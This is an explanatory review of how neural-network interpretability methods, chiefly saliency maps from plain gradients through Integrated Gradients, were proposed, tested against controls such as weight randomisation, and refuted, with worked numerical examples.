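# How interpretability methods for neural networks have been proposed, refuted and replaced, and what this shows about validating them

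## What an interpretability method claims, and how such claims come to be tested

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, and it aims for descriptions that a person can follow. Many researchers use "explainability" or "explainable AI" for the same thing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), today's general-purpose AI models are based on deep learning, in which a model learns complex relationships from very large training datasets. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." So a person who wants to know why a network turned down a loan application cannot look up the answer in the code.

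An explanation method is meant to supply that answer. It takes a trained network, and usually an input, and returns a description of what the network does, such as a picture, a diagram, a list of words or a sentence. Researchers have produced many such methods since 2013, and much of the literature concerns whether their descriptions are true.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results (often with a constant), and applies a simple rule to the sum, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which goes on to the next layer. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer produces.

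Take a network whose input is a picture of only two pixels, left and right, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Its middle layer has two units, A and B:

A = max(0, left − right)

B = max(0, left + right − 1)

output = 2 × A + 0 × B

If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.3, then A is 0.6, B is 0.2 and the output is 1.2.

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Raising the left pixel from 0.9 to 0.91 raises the output from 1.2 to 1.22, which is twice the change in the pixel, so the gradient for the left pixel is 2. For the right pixel it is −2. These gradients hold only for pictures close to this one. If the two pixels are swapped, A is 0 and stays 0 after any small change, so both gradients are 0.

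Training applies the same idea to the weights, which start out random. The training program runs the network on examples with known answers, works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose that earlier in training the weight on A was 1.5, so the output for our picture was 0.9 when the right answer was 1.2. Adding 0.1 to that weight adds 0.06 to the output, so the program increases the weight. After many thousands of these small changes the weights settle, here at 2 and 0. Each change is chosen only to reduce the error, regardless of whether a person could describe the resulting units.

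A reader can follow the whole computation in a network with two pixels and two units. A large language model does much the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what that arithmetic accomplishes.

### Four kinds of claim

The word "explanation" covers answers to rather different questions, and the evidence that supports one answer may do nothing for another.

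One question is which parts of the input mattered for a particular output. Gradients give a quick answer. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) summarises the reasoning: if a small change in an input causes a big change in the output, that input is important. In the two-pixel network, both pixels matter equally, in opposite directions. A saliency map is a picture of these results for every pixel of a photograph, and it leaves out what happens between the pixels and the output.

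Other methods describe what a single unit responds to. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe the usual procedure, which is to find or synthesise the inputs that make a unit respond most strongly and look for what they have in common. Unit A responds most strongly when the left pixel is at 1 and the right one at 0. A person shown that picture might say that A detects a bright left pixel, a dark right pixel, or a left pixel brighter than the right one. Only the last is correct, since A stays at zero when the two pixels are equally bright or equally dark. The procedure also assumes that one unit stands for one property. Davies and Khakzar point out that nothing guarantees this, because networks spread a property over several units and a single unit can respond to several unrelated things.

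A researcher may also ask what information a layer holds. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. A probe might take the activations for each word of "The cat meows for dinner" and predict whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the word's part of speech, but the network may not use it. In the two-pixel network, a probe could recover the total brightness from unit B for any picture whose total exceeds 1, even though B has no influence on the output. Barez and colleagues make the same point about real networks, where a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

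The most ambitious claim is about which internal steps cause the output. To support it, a researcher has to intervene by changing an activation, letting the rest of the calculation run, and checking the output. In the two-unit example, setting A to zero lowers the output from 1.2 to 0, while setting B to zero leaves it at 1.2, which is enough to show that the output depends on A and not on B. Barez and colleagues warn that in a large network, an intervention may confirm one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

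Errors arise when researchers report evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention works under the conditions of the test, but the researcher may not have found *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not survive a new trick for getting around refusals. Even a correct claim that a certain change would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt covers only that prompt, unless the researcher also has a causal model that links it to others. According to Joshi and colleagues,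 the literature often describes correlational evidence in causal terms.

### Faithful and plausible

Any of these claims can look right and still be false. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the network's own computation, and plausible if it looks right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should never conflate the two.

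Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. A language model helps people with a task, and the system highlights the input words that supposedly mattered to each output. In fact, it highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. The highlights are therefore useful, and those on correct outputs are also plausible, but by design none of them provides evidence of what the model relied on.

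Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but it shows that an explanation can improve people's performance and still be unfaithful, so better performance isn't enough to establish faithfulness. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of how the model reached it, because an unfaithful account does more harm if it is convincing.

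An explanation can also look wrong and be faithful. A network trained on flawed data may rely on a nonsensical cue, which a good method will then show. Drawing on earlier work, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) conclude in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that an odd-looking explanation may come from a fault in the network or in the method, and that you cannot tell which by looking at the explanation.

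### Why nobody can simply score a method

People can easily score an image classifier by comparing its labels with their own labels for the same photographs. Scoring an explanation method in the same way would require a list of true explanations, which usually doesn't exist for a sizeable network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the network well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, they cannot write out the correct explanations in advance.

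Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a network, but they lack the correct description at a level a person can use. So they use indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions, so verdicts about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. A good score on a proxy also doesn't settle much by itself. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) observes that explanations can reach similar scores and still give inconsistent accounts of the same model.

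Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three offered no evidence beyond individual examples that look convincing. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. These percentages are approximate, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample. The same team surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a challenge, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

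Tests with people are rarer still. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the papers they examined, and *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports 0.7% across a much wider literature. This is a serious gap for claims that a method helps its users. It matters less for claims of faithfulness if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that human judgement measures plausibility instead.

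### The recurring sequence

Under these conditions, many methods have gone through the same three steps. First, a method wins acceptance because its output looks meaningful. Its inventors show pictures or phrases that match what a person would expect the network to have learned. Then somebody tests the method on a null control, a case built so that the structure the method is supposed to find is absent, or compares it with a simple alternative. The method does about as well when the structure is absent, or no better than the alternative, so its output is less informative about the network than people had thought. Finally, somebody proposes a replacement, often designed to pass the test its predecessor failed, and again presents convincing examples.

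Madsen and colleagues describe the field as alternating between proposing explanation methods and debunking them. They call convincing visualisations "empty arguments" because people cannot know what a true explanation looks like. They are arguing for a change of direction, which gives them a reason to describe the record as bleak, but Jacovi and Goldberg had noticed the same run of refutations four years earlier. Jacovi and Goldberg were also uneasy about the refutations. An explanation is an approximation, so there will always be some inputs on which it departs from what the network does, and a determined critic will find them. How much a failed test counts against a method therefore depends on the test.

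Most of the damaging findings are of four kinds, and each kind appears in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) or in the survey by Barez and colleagues.

- **No dependence on the network.** The method returns much the same explanation after somebody has replaced the trained weights with random numbers, as would happen in the two-pixel case if a "saliency map" merely copied the brightness of each pixel.
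- **Instability.** The explanation changes a great deal when somebody alters a detail that should not matter, such as a tiny shift in the input that leaves the prediction where it was.
- **No gain over a simple baseline.** A cheaper procedure does the same job equally well, so the added machinery has earned nothing on that task.
- **Incompatible explanations that fit equally well.** Two or more accounts of the network agree with all the evidence collected and contradict each other.

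In the last case the explanation is not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence does not single it out from its rivals. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up.

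## Saliency maps from 2013 to 2017: each method repairs the one before

Between 2013 and 2017 researchers published at least eight ways to compute a saliency map. In most cases they also criticized an earlier method, usually fairly. Nearly all the work was on image classifiers, networks that score each category (such as "dog" or "keyboard") and output the highest-scoring one.

### What gets back through a unit

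The simplest map is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score for a category is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There a large weight, positive or negative, marks an influential pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one picture I₀ a linear function approximates it:

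S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The weights w are the gradients, and the saliency map shows their absolute value at each pixel. A single backward pass computes them all, starting with a signal of 1 at the chosen score and multiplying it by each layer's weights on the way down to the pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues showed maps for randomly selected pictures, then used maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where entrants had to draw a box around the object in each picture. Starting from the map, a standard program separated foreground from background by colour, and they drew the box around the foreground. With five guesses per picture, the method failed on 46.4% of pictures, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without object locations, and better than the same group's 50.0% failure rate a year earlier with a method that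 did train on locations. The result is evidence that large gradients tend to lie on or near the object. However, the colour program also helped locate the object, and the contest did not measure whether the network's decision depended on those pixels.

Gradient maps look grainy. A month earlier, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) had described a method with crisper results, the deconvolutional network. To see what excites a unit, Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. Many image networks contain pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so the reversed network needs records of where each maximum was, called switches. At each layer, the reversed network puts the signal back where the switches indicate, sets negative values to zero,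 and applies the layer's weights in reverse. Zeiler and Fergus removed the negative values so that reconstructed activations, like those in the original network, would never be negative.

That choice is almost the only difference between the two methods. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution matches the gradient calculation at every kind of layer except the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

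Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then ran into a practical problem. Their network had no pooling layers, and without switches deconvolution failed to produce recognisable pictures for the higher layers. Their remedy, guided backpropagation, combines the two rules. The gradient passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass. Deconvolution passes it only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. Here is what each method passes back through four ReLU units:

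| Input on the forward pass | Signal arriving from above | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| −2 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit with input 2 is active, and raising its activation would lower the score, but only the gradient shows this. The unit with input −1 is inactive, so a small change to its input has no effect on the score, yet deconvolution still passes the full 6.

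Guided backpropagation discards the most signal and gives the cleanest pictures. Springenberg and colleagues argued for it by setting the methods' pictures side by side and describing their own as "sharper". They repeated the comparison on a network that had pooling from the start, which was fairer to deconvolution, but again they compared how the pictures looked.

The discarded signals can matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with two inputs:

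f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the output is 1, and raising x₂ to 1.5 halves it. But the signal that reaches the ReLU on x₂ is −1, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation both discard it and give x₂ a score of 0, as they do for every input to this network. Leaving out the evidence against a category often makes a map look tidier.

Zeiler and Fergus had better evidence for their visualisations than appearance. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded how the network's activations and its confidence in the correct category changed. When the square covered the region that their visualisation had picked out, the activity it was meant to explain dropped sharply, and they took this to validate their other visualisations too. Because this test is an intervention, it supports the claim that the region matters. However, they demonstrated it on only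 three pictures, and a grey square is too coarse to show whether the fine edges drawn inside the region are what matters. In one of the three pictures, the strongest activity in the layer came from lettering on a car, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel, so a correct account of what activates a unit can still mislead readers about what drives the network's decision.

### Dividing up the score

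A gradient predicts how a small change to a pixel would affect the score, but someone who wants to know why the score is high may be asking how much each pixel contributed to it. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out to divide the score among the pixels, with positive shares for evidence for the category and negative shares for evidence against it.

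Their method treats the score as a quantity called relevance and hands it down layer by layer so that the total stays the same. A unit k passes its relevance Rₖ to each of its inputs i in proportion to what that input added to the unit's sum:

share passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ ÷ (sum of aₕwₕₖ over all inputs h)

where a is an activation and w a weight. Take the two-pixel network described earlier, where a left pixel of 0.9 and a right one of 0.3 gave A = 0.6 and an output of 1.2. All the relevance goes to A, since unit B has no weight in the output. A's sum consists of 0.9 from the left pixel and −0.3 from the right, so the left pixel receives 1.2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.8 and the right one −0.6. Together they make 1.2.

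A quicker way to get these numbers is to multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness. The gradients for this picture are 2 and −2, and the products are again 1.8 and −0.6. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just A Black Box* that layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input in a network of ReLUs or other piecewise-linear units, provided that the sums include the units' constants and one drops a small term that Bach and colleagues had added for numerical stability. The two methods were therefore producing the same map, although their justifications were quite different.

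Gradient times input estimates how the output would change if a pixel were set to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues' argument for preferring it to the plain gradient was again partly visual. They showed a row of pictures in which the multiplied maps look clearer. Some of that clarity comes from the photograph itself. A pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the network does with it, and large pixel values enlarge the scores, so shapes in the photograph appear in the map.

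Gradient times input can also jump when the output barely changes. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the score for x are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the constant. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed instead, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, an "empty" input such as a black image. In its basic form, it replaces each unit's gradient with the unit's change in output divided by its change in input. With a reference of 0, the score for x at 10.01 is 0.01, exactly the change in output.

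*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the fuller account of DeepLIFT, is one of the few papers from these years with tests that did not depend on how a map looks. In one test, Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to a fifth of the pixels in a handwritten digit, choosing those that a method scored as most important for "8" rather than "3" or "6", and measured how much the network's output changed. A refined version of DeepLIFT did best and guided backpropagation did poorly. In another, they planted two known patterns in artificial DNA sequences and trained a network to detect each pattern separately and both together. Guided backpropagation times input gave positive importance to one pattern when the network's task was to detect the other.

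### A map for one category

Fine-grained maps often failed to separate categories, so that a picture with a dog and a cat might yield much the same map for both. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave up detail to get a map specific to a category. Their method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Such a layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the picture, and each set produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the category's score with respect to each feature map, averages it over all positions to get a weight, and adds up the weighted maps:

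map at a position = ReLU(sum over k of αₖ × Aₖ at that position)

where Aₖ is a feature map and αₖ its average gradient. If two feature maps have activations of 4 and 3 at some position and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the position scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The result is a coarse patch of heat. To recover the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map, a combination they called Guided Grad-CAM. As Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out, this inherits the loss of negative signals.

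The evidence included experiments with people. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a shorter paper under the same name, reports that untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by looking at the explanations, even when both networks made identical predictions. This is stronger evidence than a remark about sharpness, because users couldn't have relied on the predictions, so the maps must have carried some information about the networks. It doesn't show that the highlighted pixels are the ones each network used, since users could have told the networks apart just because one set of maps was tidier.

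### When the gradient is zero

The fault that did most to shape the later methods is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, a small change in x has no effect, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Both methods therefore give x no importance, which is wrong because x is the only input and the output would be 0 without it.

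Integrated Gradients, their remedy, moves from the reference input to the actual input in a straight line and takes the gradient at every point on the way. For input i,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network, x′ is the reference and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The integral is just the average gradient along the line. In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the journey and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In practice a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points.

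Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the reference for photographs because it contains no object and gets a score near zero. Choosing a different reference can produce a different map.

It is less clear how much saturation distorts maps of real networks. Shrikumar and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input on the handwritten digits, and inferred that saturation was uncommon there. The two methods also agree in the two-pixel network. Integrated Gradients, taken along a line from black to the picture with brightnesses 0.9 and 0.3, again gives 1.8 and −0.6.

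### Axioms as a form of validation

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued for their method in a different way, after considering and rejecting the available experiments. If the score drops when someone alters the pixels that a map ranks highest, the map may be right, or the altered picture may be so unlike the training data that the network misjudges it. If a map looks odd, the fault may be the network's or the method's, as noted earlier. The researchers could think of no experiment that separated these possibilities, so they wrote down properties that any acceptable method should have and looked for a method that had them.

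Sensitivity, for example, requires that a feature get a nonzero score if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The gradient breaks this rule in the saturation example.

Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output for every input, however they are built. The network f above always gives the same output as this one:

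g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with both references at 0, DeepLIFT's basic rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of f but 2 and −1 to those of g. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Layer-wise relevance propagation also violates the axiom, while *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy it. The axiom makes sense for deciding which inputs deserve credit for the output. But a method that satisfies it must, by definition, ignore how the network gets from input to output, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes to learn about the network's internal steps.

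Completeness is the most quoted of the axioms. The scores must add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the reference:

sum of all Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness gives the size of a score a meaning, but it is easy to satisfy. A rule that assigns the whole difference to the top-left pixel and zero to every other pixel is complete for any network and any picture.

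Two years earlier, Bach and colleagues had already shown that their own conservation requirement guarantees neither a unique explanation nor a meaningful one. Their counterexample is a linear classifier. Suppose one input adds 5 to the score and the other subtracts 3, for a total of 2. The sensible division is 5 and −3. Dividing the 2 in proportion to absolute size gives 1.25 and 0.75, which also adds up to 2 but wrongly shows the second input supporting a decision it opposed.

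Reasonable methods that satisfy completeness can still disagree. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and both references at 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley value, a rule from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. The output rises to 1 only when the second input is switched on, so each input gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. They proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method following a single path from reference to input that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but the Shapley value averages over many paths, so the axioms do not identify a single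 explanation.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that axioms are the right way to compare methods because a statement like "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method and holds on every dataset. But it also holds for an untrained network, so attributions that add up to the correct total are not evidence that a map reflects anything the network has learned. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

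The best evidence for Integrated Gradients in the 2017 paper may be a chemistry example, in which the method's scores led Sundararajan and colleagues to a fact about the network that they could check without the scores. The network predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, and the method gave identical scores to several atoms with different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds had to contribute equally.

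### Averaging out the noise, and doing without gradients

SmoothGrad, from 2017, deals with the graininess of gradient maps by averaging. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) × sum of E(x + gₙ) for n = 1 to N

where E is any saliency method and each gₙ is a fresh sample of noise. In the saturation example at x = 1.1, the gradient is 0. Four noisy copies at 0.8, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.4 have gradients of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so SmoothGrad gives 0.5. At x = 2 the same noise never reaches the sloping part of the curve and the answer is still 0. Averaging therefore smooths out abrupt changes in the gradient without curing saturation.

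LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, not its gradients, so they can be applied to any model. LIME (2016) makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by hiding patches of a photograph, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum, and the weights serve as the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered copies may all fall on a flat part of the function, as in the SmoothGrad example, and that images require very many copies. SHAP (2017) approximates Shapley values. Calculating them exactly is infeasible for images, because even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be switched on in far too many orders to try. Switching pixels on one by one also produces half-finished pictures unlike anything in the training data.

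### What counted as a good map

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the new methods of these years were "often guided by visual appeal on image data". The main alternative to judging a map by its appearance or by axioms was to measure how much of it overlapped the object a person would point to. This measure assumes that the network relies on the same object. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also highlighted the leaf. If the network uses leaves to recognise butterflies, the map is correct but gets a lower overlap score for including the leaf.

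*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) compared the plain gradient, deconvolution and a hybrid that treats ReLUs as guided backpropagation does. It used their maps to separate foreground objects from backgrounds in 4,276 pictures. The baseline was a blurry blob that was the same for every picture. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true objects, divided by the total area they cover. With AlexNet, a standard image classifier, the gradient scored 57.1%, the hybrid 55.6%, deconvolution 48.3% and the blob 46.3%. But the blob labelled more pixels correctly than deconvolution did, 79.0% to 75.9%. Sharpness and accuracy in locating the object are both usually taken as signs of a good map, but the hybrid's maps were much sharper than the gradient's and no better at locating the object.

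Their more serious warning was that a map might reveal little about the unit it was supposed to explain. A backward pass depends on the unit where it starts and on information stored during the forward pass, namely which ReLUs were on and where each pooling maximum was. Mahendran and Vedaldi held the stored information fixed for a picture of a house and started from the most active unit, then from a randomly chosen unit, and then from a random mixture of all the units in the layer. With all three saliency methods, the resulting maps barely differed, particularly in the deeper layers. Each unit in the final layer stands for a category, so a map supposedly showing the evidence for one category looked much like the map for another.

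They compared the pictures by eye and printed only a few, so they didn't measure how large the dependence is. The result does fit the arithmetic, because the signal travels back through the same open ReLUs to the same recorded positions wherever it starts, and those contain much of the picture's layout. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to breaking a photograph into waves and scrambling their strengths but keeping their alignment, which is known to leave the edges of objects visible.

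The gradient and the hybrid could do well on overlap because they picked out foreground objects, but they were still poor explanations because they picked out whatever object the network had detected, regardless of the category asked about. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the maps describe individual units poorly. They also ran one backward pass with random weights to show that the area a map covers comes from the network's architecture, not from training. Two years later, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier itself and found that guided backpropagation still produced almost the same picture.

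## The randomisation tests of 2018 and the dispute over them

Replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers erases what it has learned but leaves its architecture unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues used this to test saliency maps. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the weights are randomised. The randomised network serves as a null control, so the test does not require knowing what the correct map looks like. Researchers were still applying the test to new methods in 2026, but several groups have found that it can pass useless maps and penalise reasonable ones.

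### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, computed the map, then randomised the next layer as well, and so on down to the layer nearest the pixels. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised one layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to see how much the map depended on that layer.

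"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of these labels. The network can only do this by memorising the pictures, so it does no better than chance on new ones. If a map explains how a network recognises digits, it should look different for a network that can't recognise them. One of the paper's reviewers was not entirely convinced, because the features that help a network memorise a picture may be the same ones that help it classify the picture.

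Besides Inception v3, they used a small convolutional network and a network of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. They trained these on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothes.

They compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two were Spearman rank correlations, one calculated with the signs of the scores and one without. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of the edges in them. To check that unrelated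 images would not also score highly, they compared real saliency maps with random noise, and got values very close to 0 on all four measures.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For one network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every weight.

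"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the failing methods to an edge detector, standard image software that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses neither a network nor training, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird, and knows that the network answered "bird", may easily assume that the outline shows the reason for the answer.

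Edges can appear in a map even when the weights are random. In a network that has one convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters and adds up the results, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. Across an even patch of sky, the pattern of active units doesn't change, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a roof, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. A reviewer objected that such a network does little besides detect edges and add them up, so a map full of edges might accurately describe what it does.

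### Why Integrated Gradients got two verdicts

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps from randomised networks still showed the object in the picture, but the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero.

Both results follow from the multiplication by pixel values. Suppose a picture has two pixels, of brightness 9 and 1. For a network with gradients of 0.5 and −0.7, gradient times input gives scores of 4.5 and −0.7. For a network with gradients of −0.4 and 0.6, the scores are −3.6 and 0.6. The two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders, but both rank the bright pixel first once the signs are removed. A heat map drawn without signs will therefore show the bright parts of the photograph for almost any network.

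Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients had raised this point before the conference paper appeared. In June 2018 Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied to a short workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. The workshop paper made the broader claim that explanations from random and trained networks look alike and score as similar, but its similarity scores were computed without regard to sign. It reported a "remarkable consistency" even in the maps of the plain gradient, which would later pass the randomisation tests.

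Sundararajan and Taly found a further problem with the MNIST digits. Nearly 80% of a typical picture is black, and those pixels always score zero when the reference is black. Spearman correlation counts these shared zeros as agreement. Two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 after just half the entries in each are set to zero, in the same places.

They recalculated the correlation on the non-black pixels alone, still without signs. It dropped sharply when they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.42, so the remaining correlation isn't evidence that the maps shared anything besides the picture. When they restored the signs, the original measure fell to 0.

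They also criticised how the maps were drawn. In their randomised networks, the output for the original category dropped, so by completeness the map's total also shrank towards zero. Scaling every map to full brightness hides this change. When positive and negative scores were shown in separate colours, parts of an "8" visibly changed colour after randomisation.

The reply covered one method and one dataset, and Sundararajan and Taly said they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy. They also conceded that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers. So the scores of Integrated Gradients depend on the weights, but someone looking at an unsigned heat map may not be able to see this. The conference paper addressed these concerns and reported both kinds of correlation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, still warns that earlier versions of the paper gave significantly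 different and more extreme results.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the explanation by leaving out the multiplication. Without it, the maps for Inception looked random after the researchers randomised the top few layers, and SSIM was almost half its value with the multiplication.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues then tested text, using BERT, a language model that they had trained further to judge whether film reviews were positive. After randomisation, the explanations no longer resembled the originals, with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores largely cancel out, and the list, unlike a photograph, has no visible shape. A method's result on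 photographs may therefore not carry over to text. However, part of the difference may come from the measures used, which were SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, for text. They also checked only about ten examples of each kind.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the picture

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test. It analyses a network with random weights, in which one convolutional layer is followed by one fully connected layer, and proves that with enough filters the network's guided backpropagation map is approximately the input picture.

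For example, suppose a patch of the picture has two pixels, with values 1 and 0. The filters have weights (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). Each filter occurs twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. Only the filters that start with 0.8 respond to this patch, since the others produce negative sums.

- **Gradient:** it adds up all the responding filters, each multiplied by its output weight. The +1 copies and −1 copies cancel, and the result is (0, 0).
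- **Guided backpropagation:** it discards the negative output weights. What remains is (0.8, 0.6) + (0.8, −0.6) = (1.6, 0), which is the original patch, only brighter.
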